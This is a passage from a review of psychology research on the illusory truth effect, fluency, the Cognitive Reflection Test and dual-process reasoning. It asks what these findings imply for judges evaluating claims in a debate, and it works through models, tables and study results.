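### Reading, leaning and weighing

Average ratings don't reveal what repetition changes in the course of a judgment. In *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, Annika Stump and colleagues tried to find out from response times. Their diffusion model had one threshold for "true" and one for "false", and repetition could affect three parts of it:

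- Non-decision time covers reading the statement and pressing the key. Easier reading shortens it.
- The starting point is a person's leaning before weighing any evidence. If it lies closer to the "true" threshold, the person has a response bias.
- The drift rate is the average speed at which evidence builds up towards one of the answers.

In the first experiment, 75 people judged statements 10 minutes or a week after first seeing them. Repetition changed all three parts, and the changes were smaller after a week. But people start weighing a statement while they are still reading it, so the two are hard to separate. To separate them, the second experiment had 81 people read a question first and then judge a one-word answer. They read repeated questions faster and still leaned towards "true". Once they had seen the answer, however, evidence built up no faster for repeated items than for new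 ones. The drift rates differed only when Stump and colleagues included the reading time. They suggest that people begin gathering evidence as they read the question. The difference may also partly reflect faster reading rather than faster gathering of evidence.

If repetition only gives people an initial leaning toward "true", more thinking should help, because the leaning matters less as they gather evidence. Careful people should mostly overcome it, and hurried people should be affected most. If repetition instead raises the drift rate, it keeps adding to belief for as long as they deliberate. In *Judging fast and slow*, Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann (2021) expected time pressure to increase the effect of repetition, but it didn't in any of three experiments. That result is hard to explain if repetition only creates an initial leaning, though time pressure may have changed other parts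 of the process too.

### Does knowledge protect people?

Repeating a statement can make it more believable even when it contradicts common knowledge. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found this in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), using statements such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth". Researchers had long assumed that repetition could sway people only on matters they knew nothing about. One objection was that participants' knowledge was checked only after the experiment, which could have changed their answers to the knowledge check. *Repetition increases Perceived Truth even for Known Falsehoods* reports the same result when the check came first.

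Fazio and colleagues then asked whether people consult their knowledge before or after they rely on fluency. They wrote each possibility as a decision tree with three probabilities. K is the probability that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge and answers correctly. F is the probability that the person relies on fluency and answers "true", and repetition raises it. G is the probability that a person who is guessing answers "true".

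In the knowledge-first tree, a person searches memory and, on finding the answer, gives it. Only if the search fails can fluency lead to the answer "true", and only if fluency also fails does the person guess. In the fluency-first tree, a fluent statement gets the answer "true" straight away, and the person searches memory only when the statement isn't fluent enough. For a false statement, the probability of wrongly answering "true" is:

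Knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

Fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose that repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.3 and that guesses are evenly split (G = 0.5). The trees then give these error rates:

| False statement | New | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Well known to be false (K = 0.9), knowledge first | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Well known to be false (K = 0.9), fluency first | 14.5% | 33.5% |
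| Nothing known (K = 0), either tree | 55% | 65% |

If knowledge comes first, repetition hardly affects a well-known falsehood. If fluency comes first, it more than doubles the error rate.

For true statements, the order makes no difference. A person wrongly answers "false" only if knowledge, fluency and guessing all fail to produce "true", which has probability (1 − K) × (1 − F) × (1 − G) in both trees. So researchers can tell the trees apart only by using false statements that people know are false.

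Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first tree fitted their data better. In *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, published online in December 2025, Anat Shechter and Karl Christoph Klauer argue that the comparison was unfair to the knowledge-first tree because it assumed that people retrieve knowledge equally often for true and false statements. They think a true statement is a better reminder. "Animals in the desert are often nocturnal, which means they sleep during the day" matches what a person has stored in memory. If the sentence ends with "night" instead, the person has to retrieve the fact and also notice the contradiction. They therefore allowed K to be lower for false statements, and merged two parts of the tree that the data couldn't separate. The two accounts then did about equally well in a reanalysis of seven data sets from six papers.

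They also doubt that the people in Fazio and colleagues' experiments knew well enough that the "known" falsehoods were false. In one experiment, a false statement counted as known if 60% of an earlier group had answered correctly. In another, participants showed their knowledge by choosing between the true and false versions side by side, which is easier than recognizing a false statement shown alone.

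Shechter and Klauer then ran two experiments of their own, with 324 participants in total. In the first, 198 people judged truths, plausible falsehoods and wildly implausible ones. The effect of repetition was d = 0.37 for truths, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for implausible ones. The knowledge-first tree fitted these results well, but the fluency-first tree didn't, even in a version that allowed repetition to have a smaller effect on the fluency of implausible statements.

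The second experiment is less convincing. Before each statement, 126 students in Freiburg read a hint. For the false claim that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine, a useful hint was that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. Useful hints made the students much more accurate. If knowledge comes first, they should also have reduced the effect of repetition, but they didn't. Repetition also had a larger effect on truths than on falsehoods, which neither tree predicts. The knowledge-first tree fitted better than its rival, but a statistical test rejected it as well (p = 0.001).

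The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Even in Shechter and Klauer's first experiment, repetition made implausible falsehoods slightly more believable, so knowledge didn't protect people completely. But a statement's truth affected their answers far more than repetition did. Schmidt and Heck (2024), in *New Preprint on Repetition-Based Truth Effect*, point to another way to compare the accounts. If knowledge comes first, repetition should make people readier to say "true" when they lack knowledge. If fluency comes first, repetition should also make them worse at telling truths from falsehoods.

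The order may matter less in a debate, because debaters are supposed to know more than the judge. When the judge knows nothing relevant, both trees lead to the same answer, and repetition has its full effect. The order starts to matter once a debater reminds the judge of a relevant fact or establishes one the judge can later recall.

### Ease without repetition

Repeating a statement makes it easier to process, but also leaves a memory of it. A person might reasonably think that a claim heard twice has more support. If ease itself affects belief, other ways of making a statement easier to process should also make people more likely to believe it.

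In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that stood out well or poorly against the background. People were somewhat more likely to judge the legible ones true. The result is elegant because print colour has no bearing on whether such statements are true. But the effect was small, and Aktepe and Heck recently failed to find any effect of contrast, so it is doubtful how dependable the effect is. Contrast usually has a smaller effect than repetition, but reviewers of Ye and colleagues' article pointed out in the *Peer Review File* that this doesn't show that ease of seeing matters less than ease of understanding. Researchers would first have to ensure that both manipulations made statements feel easier by the same amount.

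Rhyme changes how a sentence sounds but barely changes its meaning. Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh (2000) gave people unfamiliar sayings in either a rhyming version, such as "Woes unite foes", or a non-rhyming one, such as "Woes unite enemies". People rated the rhyming versions as more accurate descriptions of human behaviour. The advantage shrank when the researchers told them to separate a saying's poetic quality from its claim, as the feelings-as-information theory predicts. But rhyme can also make a sentence sound like an established proverb, so its effect may not come from ease of processing alone.

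Photographs that provide no evidence for a claim can also make people believe it more, though in Newman and colleagues' experiments they did so only when participants also saw claims without photos. The photos may help people imagine what a claim is about, and concrete wording might work the same way. Jochim Hansen and Michaela Wänke reported in 2010 that people believed trivia more when the wording was concrete, for example when a sentence described counting Hamburg's bridges rather than the city holding a record for bridges. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019), in *The effect of concrete wording on truth judgements*, registered their methods in advance and repeated the experiment twice, once in person and once online. Both times the effect was about a tenth of a standard deviation, and they couldn't distinguish it from zero.

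Repetition has a well-documented effect on belief, but the evidence for other sources of ease is thinner, and the two that researchers have recently retested, contrast and concrete wording, held up poorly. This weakens the case that people take any feeling of ease as a sign of truth. It also matters for simple falsehoods, which are easy to process because of their wording and content rather than repetition. Technical vocabulary makes a claim harder to read but may also make the speaker seem expert, so harder wording needn't lower belief.

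### What people were judging

Henderson and colleagues mapped 181 studies and found that the usual experiment is narrow. Three quarters of the studies used trivia, and 82% repeated statements word for word, compared with 4% that repeated only the gist. In 85%, participants saw each statement once before the test, which usually followed in the same session. More than half the studies used students, and every published study had a lead author who worked in one of 12 Western countries. Only 8% checked whether participants already knew the answers.

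Researchers use trivia statements that people can't easily judge in these experiments, so that even a weak influence will show up in the ratings. The effect should therefore be smaller when people have better evidence to judge by. The smaller effect for news headlines fits this, since researchers have often used real headlines without selecting them for ambiguity, and readers can tell many of the false ones from the true.

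Participants in the usual experiment also judge each statement by itself, with no reasons given for it, no challenges to it and no competing answer to the same question. Most people in this situation believe repeated statements more, although Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder (2020), in *The truth revisited*, found a minority who reliably believe them less. A participant who has never heard of Osorno can't work out which country it is in, however long she thinks about it. The disease-test problem, by contrast, contains all the information needed to reject the tempting answer.

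## Reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer

Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, with the bat priced at $1.00 more than the ball. What is the price of the ball? Like the disease-test problem, this one includes all the information needed to solve it, and the arithmetic is much easier. Most people still give the wrong answer, 10 cents.

To solve it, let x be the price of the ball in dollars. The bat costs x + 1.00, so:

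x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

2x = 0.10

x = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. A quick check would show that the tempting answer, 10 cents, is wrong, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

One explanation, which *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* mentions, is that $1.10 splits so naturally into $1 and 10 cents that the answer becomes hard to resist. Someone who makes that split has read "$1.00 more than the ball" as "$1.00", and so does a single subtraction. The correct price is half of what the subtraction gives:

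price of the ball = (total − difference) / 2

Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, reports that people do much better on a version of the problem in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. He thinks these numbers lead people to calculate more. The error may also be easier to notice, because subtracting 13 from 37 gives 24 cents for the bagel and leaves only 13 cents for the banana, which is supposed to cost more.

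### The Cognitive Reflection Test

Frederick combined the bat-and-ball problem with two others to make the CRT. In one, 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and people must say how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets. In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake after 48 days, and people must say when it covered half the lake. The table gives the results from *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*. The remaining participants left the question blank.

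| Problem | Correct answer | Tempting answer | Correct | Tempting error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 5 cents | 10 cents | 28.3% | 68.1% | 2.3% |
| Widgets | 5 minutes | 100 minutes | 55.0% | 33.1% | 10.0% |
| Lily pads | 47 days | 24 days | 53.0% | 34.9% | 8.0% |

About 97% of the wrong answers to the bat-and-ball problem were 10 cents. *Slower is not always better* reports almost the same share, 259 out of 274. If people missed the problem because they were bad at arithmetic, their errors should be scattered.

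Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates. On average, they solved 1.24 of the three problems. A third solved none, and 17% solved all three. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had the highest average, fewer than half solved all three. Later results are similar. *Does the Cognitive Reflection Test Work with Chinese College Students?* cites a meta-analysis of 116 studies in which 32% of answers to the bat-and-ball problem were correct.

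The tempting answer often comes first even to people who get the problem right. Frederick found that some of them had written 10 cents in the margin and crossed it out, whereas nobody had crossed out 5 cents in favour of 10. When he asked people to estimate how many others would solve the problem, those who had got it wrong thought it was easier. People who had answered 10 cents guessed that 92% would solve it, while those who had answered 5 cents guessed 62%. Both guesses were far too high.

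### Why the first answer usually stands

Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick discussed the bat-and-ball problem in 2002 as a case of people answering an easier question than the one asked. Their explanation belongs to a family of dual-process theories called default-interventionist. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) defends a version of this approach against its critics. In these theories, a fast process produces an answer effortlessly, and that answer stands by default unless slow thinking intervenes. Slow thinking uses working memory, the limited capacity for holding information in mind while using it. People tend to avoid the effort of slow thinking when they already have an answer.

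The account predicts that correct answers take longer and that people give fewer of them when hurried or distracted. In *Slower is not always better*, correct answers to the bat-and-ball problem did take longer than answers of 10 cents. But De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll in which hurrying and distracting people lowered accuracy on a wide range of reasoning problems only from 62% to 52%. If correct answers to these problems always required slow thinking, accuracy should have fallen much further.

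In 2011, Valerie Thompson and colleagues proposed that whether people reconsider a first answer depends on their "feeling of rightness", a sense of how likely the answer is to be correct. They asked participants for a quick answer and a rating of how right it felt, then let them reconsider for as long as they liked. When the first answer felt less right, people spent longer reconsidering and changed their answer more often. Answers that came to mind quickly felt more right. Ease may therefore make a simple falsehood seem true and also make people less likely to check it.

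Ackerman and Morsanyi (2023), in *We know what stops you from thinking forever*, argue that people generally regulate their mental effort by monitoring their own confidence. This works well when confidence follows accuracy. The estimates Frederick collected suggest that confidence doesn't follow accuracy on the bat-and-ball problem, because people who got it wrong saw less reason to reconsider than people who got it right.

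### People who are right at once

Thompson's procedure of asking for two answers later became the basis of the main challenge to the default-interventionist account. Researchers now do more to prevent slow thinking before the first answer. In *Adieu Bias*, for example, participants memorised the positions of four dots in a three-by-three grid, then had three seconds to answer a reasoning problem, and afterwards had to pick out the dot pattern from four options. They also gave a second answer, meant to reflect deliberate thought. If people reach correct answers by correcting a first mistake, most of those whose second answer is right should have given a wrong first answer.

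Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested this prediction in four experiments in *Fast logic?* and followed them with seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem in *The Smart System 1* (2019). Many of the people whose final answer was correct had also answered correctly at first. Hendrick, in *Rethinking Fast and Slow*, puts the share at about 70% in experiments of this kind. *The smart intuitor* (Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys, 2020) reports that cognitive capacity predicts correct first answers better than it predicts successful corrections.

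The 70% is a share of only the people who ended up right, and most people get the bat-and-ball problem wrong both times. A recent study of a different kind of mistake is detailed enough to show how these two facts fit together.

Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, used questions such as "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer "two", although they know that the story is about Noah. In the first experiment, 100 Americans answered 20 trivia questions, half of them containing an impostor like Moses. They could choose between a natural answer, a wrong answer, "don't know" and a statement that the question couldn't be answered in this form. For the first answer they had five seconds and a dot pattern to remember, and for the second they had no limits. The questions with impostors produced these results:

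| First answer | Final answer | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 62.9% |
| Wrong | Correct | 16.7% |
| Correct | Correct | 19.2% |
| Correct | Wrong | 1.2% |

Slightly more than half of the correct final answers were correct from the start (19.2 out of 35.9). But people corrected only about a fifth of their initial mistakes (16.7 out of 79.6), even with unlimited time. This matters for oversight because people can sometimes spot a falsehood immediately, but those who miss it at first usually keep missing it.

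Participants had some awareness of their mistakes, however. Their confidence averaged 72% when they gave a wrong first answer to a question with an impostor, compared with 90% when they correctly answered an ordinary question. Beucler and colleagues conclude that people noticed something was wrong even when they had little chance to reflect. Everyone had been told in the instructions that some questions were impossible to answer, which may have helped. A reader who isn't expecting false premises would probably notice fewer of them.

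### Competing intuitions

De Neys argues that the default-interventionist account has a logical problem as well. Slow thinking is supposed to start when the fast answer conflicts with the answer slow thinking would give. But to detect that conflict, a person would need the slow answer, and so would already have done the slow thinking. Adding a third process to compare the two answers doesn't help, because it would need the slow answer too.

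His solution is that both answers can come to mind quickly. People have practised ratios, fractions and simple algebra for years at school, so the correct answer may also have become intuitive, though usually less strongly than the tempting one. In his model, each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, and uncertainty (U) depends on how far apart the two strengths are:

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

Slow thinking starts when U passes a threshold. The strengths in this example are invented, and the threshold is 0.6:

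| Strength of "10 cents" | Strength of "5 cents" | U | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | The person says 10 cents without hesitation |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | The person says 10 cents but has some doubt |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | The person stops to think |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | The person says 5 cents at once |

The model can account for both the quick correct answers and the lowered confidence of people who get a problem wrong. It also fits with the same person finding one CRT problem easy and another hard. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, a first-person essay, describes feeling no pull towards the wrong answers to the widget and lily pad problems, because of well-trained intuitions about ratios and exponential growth. The bat-and-ball problem still takes its writer about a minute, and the wrong answer gets in the way throughout.

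Slow thinking changes the strengths of the intuitions and stops when U falls below the threshold again. The correct answer may not have become stronger by then. A person may look for reasons to believe the tempting answer, and if she finds some, she will stop thinking and be more confident in the wrong answer.

Experiments by Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick suggest that this is common. In one, described in CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts*, they told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball $10. Another group worked out the prices from a version of the bat-and-ball problem, and most of them got the same two figures. Everyone then had to say whether the prices differed by $100. Almost nobody who had been told the prices thought so, but three-quarters of the people who had worked them out tried to argue that they did. In other experiments, many participants still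 got the problem wrong after a hint that 10 cents was incorrect, and many kept their first answer even after learning the correct one.

This is discouraging for debate, which relies on judges giving up a wrong answer once someone points out the error. But the group that was told the prices had no trouble subtracting one from the other. A judge may find it easier to recognize a falsehood when a debater states it than when she has already reached it herself.

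### Doubts about fast logic

Meyer also doubts that many people solve the bat-and-ball problem by intuition. He points out that participants in an earlier study answered several modified versions of the problem and gave many of their quick correct answers in later trials. They might have worked out a method on an early version and applied it quickly to the others. Comparing only each participant's first trial would be a fairer test of whether the correct answer can be intuitive. According to CUHK Business School, Meyer and Frederick found that time limits and mental load greatly reduced the share of people who solved the problem, while encouraging people to take longer barely helped.

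De Neys concedes that dual-process theories don't say how many seconds separate intuition from deliberation, so a defender of the older account can always reply that participants thought a little before their first answer, whatever the deadline. He adds that tightening the deadline and increasing the load usually doesn't change the results.

Papers from 2025 disagree about how far people can reason logically by intuition. *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm* finds that people can pick up the logical structure of a problem through fast processing, which contradicts the default-interventionist account. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* casts some doubt on logical intuition. It discusses experiments in which people like logically valid conclusions slightly more than invalid ones, even though they aren't asked about logic.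 Some researchers took this preference as a sign of logical intuition, but people with less working memory available, either in general or because of a memory task, are worse at telling valid and invalid conclusions apart, which suggests that the preference partly depends on slow thinking.

Other critics reject the division into two systems. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that intuitive and deliberate judgments follow the same kinds of rules, and that people differ in which rule they pick. In 2018, David Melnikoff and John Bargh objected that the features of each supposed system don't reliably occur together, since a process can be both fast and intentional, for example. Evans and Stanovich answer that such criticisms apply to only some dual-process theories. They define deliberate thinking by its use of working memory and its role in thinking about hypothetical situations,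 so it doesn't have to be correct or even especially slow.

*Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* (2025) calls the usual explanation of the bat-and-ball problem an oversimplification and recommends looking at how people's answers are distributed. Vague hunches about the price should produce a spread of guesses, but nearly everyone who is wrong says exactly 10 cents, as if they had chosen the wrong calculation and done it correctly.

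For a debate, whether more thinking helps matters more than how many systems of thinking there are. On the evidence so far, more thinking helps a minority of the people who start out wrong, whichever theory is right.

### Does careful thought weaken the pull of ease?

If people who are thinking quickly judge truth by how easily they process a statement, they should do so less when they have the capacity and motivation to think carefully. *Judging the Truth-Value of a Statement* (Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello, 2016) tested this by varying capacity and motivation while people judged statements. Earlier researchers had mostly interfered with people's first exposure to the statements.

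In the first experiment, 113 students heard a series of statements and later rated the truth of 20 written ones, half of which they had already heard. Some had to remember a string of eight characters while they rated the statements, and others could write it down beforehand. The experimenters asked for either a first impression or a careful and accurate judgment. Among students who were asked to be careful and had nothing to remember, repetition raised ratings by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale. In the other three groups, it raised them by about 1.6 points on average. Repetition therefore had a smaller effect only when students had both the capacity and the motivation to judge carefully, and even then roughly two-thirds of the effect remained.

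The second experiment, with 62 students, used colour contrast instead of repetition. Careful students without a memory task rated the easy-to-read statements as less true than the hard-to-read ones (d = 0.74), while the other groups rated them as more true, as is usual (d = 0.53). Garcia-Marques and colleagues think the careful students noticed that print colour was irrelevant and overcorrected for it. They think people try less hard to discount familiarity because they regard it as a reasonable sign of truth. This agrees with the feelings-as-information theory.

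The contrast result is fragile, because each group had only about 15 students and Aktepe and Heck later found no effect of contrast. The reduction in the repetition effect is more believable, but it comes from a single experiment with modest statistical support (p = 0.02). It is also hard to reconcile with Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann's finding that time pressure does not change the repetition effect. Time pressure and a memory task may interfere with different things. In the contrast experiment, students with a memory task took longer over each statement than students without one who were giving first impressions, so they may have compensated for the distraction by working more slowly.

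Garcia-Marques and colleagues didn't record which statements were true, so they can't say whether careful students judged more accurately or just more cautiously. Two earlier studies they cite found that people who enjoy effortful thinking are no less susceptible to repetition. A debate judge will usually be motivated, but someone following a long argument may have as little spare capacity as a student memorising eight characters.

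### What the test measures

Frederick defines cognitive reflection as the ability or disposition to resist reporting the first answer that comes to mind. A CRT score doesn't separate the ability from the disposition, and it also depends on mathematical skill. Someone who doubts the answer of 10 cents but gets the algebra wrong scores the same as someone who never doubted it. In Frederick's data, CRT scores correlated at 0.46 with scores on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, but at only 0.24 with scores on the verbal section and 0.22 with how much people say they enjoy thinking.

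Some researchers go further and regard the CRT as an intelligence test, a view cited in *Italian adaptation and validation of the International Cognitive Ability Resource 16 sample test* (2026). A high share of the errors on the bat-and-ball problem are the tempting answer, which suggests that the CRT doesn't measure only mathematical skill, because people who are bad at arithmetic should make other mistakes too. But people who are good with numbers may find the right answer as quickly as others find the wrong one, so two people can get the same score even though only one of them had to reflect. The two-response experiments suggest that this happens often.

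Familiarity also affects scores, because many participants in online studies have already seen the famous bat-and-ball problem. People who have taken the test before score slightly higher, and someone who remembers the right answer doesn't have to resist the tempting wrong one. Michał Białek and Gordon Pennycook nevertheless reported in 2017 that the test predicts other measures about as well among people who have seen it before as among those who haven't. Familiarity seems to be a bigger problem for interpreting one person's score than for comparing people within a large group.

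Verbal versions avoid most of the arithmetic. One question in Keela Thomson and Daniel Oppenheimer's CRT-2 asks what place a runner is in after passing the person in second place. The tempting answer is first, but the correct answer is second. *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?* (2026) used the CRT-2 to measure reflection in a study of clickbait, and describes its correlation with the original test as moderate. Some verbal tests also include Moses questions, which need no mathematics. Beucler and colleagues found that people often answer these correctly without time to reflect, so a high score on them isn't clear evidence of reflection either.

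A correlation between scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test and belief in false news could reflect better intuitions, general ability or a habit of questioning first answers. Of these, only the habit is something a person judging claims could adopt just by deciding to think twice.

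## Whether reflective people are better at telling true from false

Most research on reflection and belief uses news headlines. Participants read a mix of true headlines and headlines that fact-checkers have rated false, and judge how accurate each one is. Researchers check whether people with higher CRT scores are better at telling the two apart.

### How well people do overall

Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 303 effect sizes from experiments with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news, a difference psychologists call truth discernment. The difference was large (d = 1.12), and 298 of the 303 effect sizes were in this direction. In the studies with data on individuals, 80% of participants rated true headlines as more accurate on average than false ones.

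Pfänder and Altay also compared how far people wrongly believed false news with how far they wrongly doubted true news. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), participants rated false headlines 0.36 and true headlines 0.60 on average, before any weighting of the studies. They were therefore off by 0.36 on false news and by 0.40 on true news, a slight bias towards scepticism. In the full analysis, this bias was d = 0.32.

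This result fits poorly with Daniel Gilbert's proposal that people must first accept a claim in order to understand it, which implies that their mistakes should mostly consist of believing too much. It fits better with the idea that people learn from experience to lean towards "true", because a learned lean should weaken wherever they expect to be misled. Pfänder and Altay point out that trust in the news is low in much of the world, and that scepticism was stronger when headlines looked like social media posts, with a picture and an introductory line, than when they were plain text.

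The scepticism may also depend on which headlines researchers choose. In three of the papers, with 10,170 participants, researchers collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them. Participants in those studies were worse at telling true headlines from false ones and tended to believe too much. In most other studies, the false headlines came from fact-checking websites. False news tends to be more sensational and surprising than true news, so many of those headlines probably sounded wrong immediately. The large average for discernment is therefore weak evidence that people would reject a simple falsehood, which sounds right.

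### Telling true from false, and being cautious

A person can avoid believing false news by being good at spotting it or by doubting everything. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions, separates the two. It measures the ability to tell true from false as:

d′ = z(share of true headlines accepted) − z(share of false headlines accepted)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who accepts 70% of true headlines and 30% of false ones has a d′ of about 1.0, as does someone who accepts 50% of true headlines and 15% of false ones. The second person believes half as many falsehoods only because she is more cautious about accepting headlines in general.

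General caution like this wouldn't help a judge in a debate, because it lowers belief in both answers and the judge still has to pick one. The judge's ability to tell the answers apart would affect the verdict, as would anything that makes one answer more acceptable than the other.

*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 256,337 judgments by 11,561 Americans in 31 experiments. Participants were right 68% of the time and did about equally well on true and false headlines, so these data show no overall scepticism. The table gives the estimated effects of analytic thinking (measured with the CRT), of a headline that suits the reader's politics, and of familiarity.

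| | Ability to tell true from false (d′) | Tendency to answer "true" |
|---|---|---|
| More analytic reader | +0.66 | −0.19 |
| Headline suits reader's party | +0.10 (not distinguishable from zero) | +0.29 |
| Reader reports having seen the headline | +0.16 (not distinguishable from zero) | +1.03 |

The first two rows compare a reader or headline one standard deviation above average with one that is one standard deviation below. Average d′ was 1.19, so the more analytic reader has a d′ of 1.52 and the less analytic reader 0.86. If neither leans towards "true" or "false", the more analytic reader should get about 78% of headlines right and the less analytic reader about 67%. This difference is useful, but the more analytic reader would still get more than one headline in five wrong.

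Familiarity has the largest effect in the table. Its estimated shift of 1.03 would raise the chance that someone accepts a headline as true from 30% to 69%. But this estimate comes from only six studies and relies on people's reports of what they had seen before. Some may have thought a headline was familiar because they believed it. In experiments that control who has seen a headline, the effect of repetition is much smaller.

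### Whether reflection makes people more partisan

Psychologists disagree about how people use reasoning when politics is involved. The classical view is that reasoning helps people correct mistaken intuitions. The legal scholar Dan Kahan has defended the rival view that people use reasoning to protect the beliefs of their own group, so the best reasoners should be the most partisan.

Sultan and colleagues found some support for the rival view. A headline's politics had a larger effect on the tendency to answer "true" among more analytic readers (about 0.37) than among less analytic ones (about 0.21). They call this pattern motivated reflection, but advise caution because it is small and large studies designed to detect it have not found it.

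Ross, Rand and Pennycook (2021), in *Beyond “fake news”*, seem to contradict it. They asked about half of their 1,973 American participants to judge true headlines, false headlines and "hyperpartisan" ones, which describe real events in a misleading way. People with higher CRT scores were never worse at telling true headlines from the other two kinds, and in most comparisons they were better. In a sample from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, the correlation between CRT scores and the ability to tell true from false headlines ranged from 0.32 to 0.42, depending on the reader's politics and the headline's. In a second sample, matched to the American population on several characteristics, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.30. More reflective people were also no more likely to believe false headlines that suited their own side.

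These results are compatible with Sultan and colleagues' estimates, because reflection can make people more partisan and more accurate at the same time. Combining all the estimates for analytic thinking and politics gives the following chances that a typical reader accepts a headline:

| Headline | Less analytic reader | More analytic reader |
|---|---|---|
| False, suits reader's party | 39% | 23% |
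| False, suits the other party | 33% | 15% |
| True, suits reader's party | 73% | 80% |
| True, suits the other party | 64% | 66% |

The more analytic reader believes fewer falsehoods of both kinds, including convenient ones. The extra partisanship appears mainly in the last row, where being analytic gives almost no advantage. Ross and colleagues found weak evidence of the same pattern among people who preferred Donald Trump to Hillary Clinton. In the Mechanical Turk sample, the more reflective of them were less likely to accept true headlines that favoured Democrats (r = −0.21). The correlation in the second sample was weaker and could easily have arisen by chance, and Clinton supporters showed no such pattern.

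Other researchers have found no motivated reflection. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, tested 274 Americans on political headlines and 222 people, most of them British, on claims about COVID-19 vaccines. CRT scores correlated at 0.30 and 0.32 with the ability to tell true from false. They did not reliably correlate with general caution or with the tendency to accept claims that suited a person's existing views. An earlier analysis by Batailler and colleagues, cited in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, also found no motivated reflection. The evidence that reflection goes with better discernment is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it increases partisanship. But nobody has good evidence that reflection reduces partisanship, so reflective people could still favour claims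 they would like to be true.

### Conspiracy theories, and how small the correlation is

Yelbuz, Madan and Alper (2022), in *Reflective thinking predicts lower conspiracy beliefs*, combined 145 samples and found that more reflective people also believe less in conspiracy theories, with a correlation of −0.189 (95% interval from −0.206 to −0.172). The correlation was somewhat stronger (−0.219) when researchers used tests such as the CRT and asked about specific theories. Small studies didn't report larger effects than big ones, so selective publication is unlikely to explain the result.

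Less than 4% of the variation in conspiracy belief goes along with reflection, a share found by squaring the correlation. If both traits follow a normal distribution, about 44% of the more reflective half of people would have above-average belief in conspiracy theories, compared with 56% of the less reflective half. Yelbuz and colleagues regard the correlation as close to medium-sized by the standards of psychology, and large enough for practical use. It might be useful for predicting averages in large groups, but it would be a poor basis for choosing individuals to judge claims.

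Conspiracy questionnaires also tend to measure belief in dubious claims but not in comparable true ones, a problem the headline studies mostly avoid. Someone who doubts everything therefore gets the same score as someone who judges well, so a negative correlation between reflection and conspiracy belief could come from either caution or discernment.

### What else could explain the correlation

None of these studies shows that reflecting more makes a person more accurate. People with high CRT scores tend to be more able in general, and may know more about the news. Formal education doesn't seem to explain their advantage, since Sultan and colleagues found that it made no clear difference to discernment. Carelessness could also create a correlation even if reflection does nothing, because people who click through an online survey without reading will do badly on both the CRT and the headlines.

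Hubeny and colleagues' data suggest that other traits are involved besides cognitive reflection. People with high CRT scores also tended to be open to evidence against their own views, to see little profundity in randomly generated nonsense, and to be less inclined towards conspiracy theories. A single factor shared by all four measures accounted for most of their relationship with discernment. The CRT's remaining contribution was inconsistent across the two studies.

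Experiments can rule out some of these explanations. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, having to hurry made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but no more inclined to answer "true". Since the researchers controlled the time limit, differences in knowledge or ability can't explain this result. It shows that some thinking time is useful, but not that people with low CRT scores would catch up if they thought for longer. Most people who start with a wrong answer to a reasoning problem still get it wrong after more thought.

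Most of this evidence is American, but similar results are appearing elsewhere. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a function of motivated reasoning and news topic*, Bertolotti, Catellani and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 3,025 Italians and found that those who got less enjoyment from thinking were more susceptible to fake news. This is also a correlation, and enjoyment of thinking is only weakly related to CRT scores.

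### Reflective people and repetition

If reflective people judge better because they question whatever feels true at first, repetition should affect them less. De keersmaecker, Dunning and colleagues tested this in seven studies with 2,196 participants (*Investigating the Robustness of the Illusory Truth Effect Across Individual Differences*, 2020). Six studies used trivia and one political headlines. For each person, they subtracted the average rating of new statements from that of repeated ones, and checked whether this difference was related to intelligence, thinking style or the desire for firm answers.

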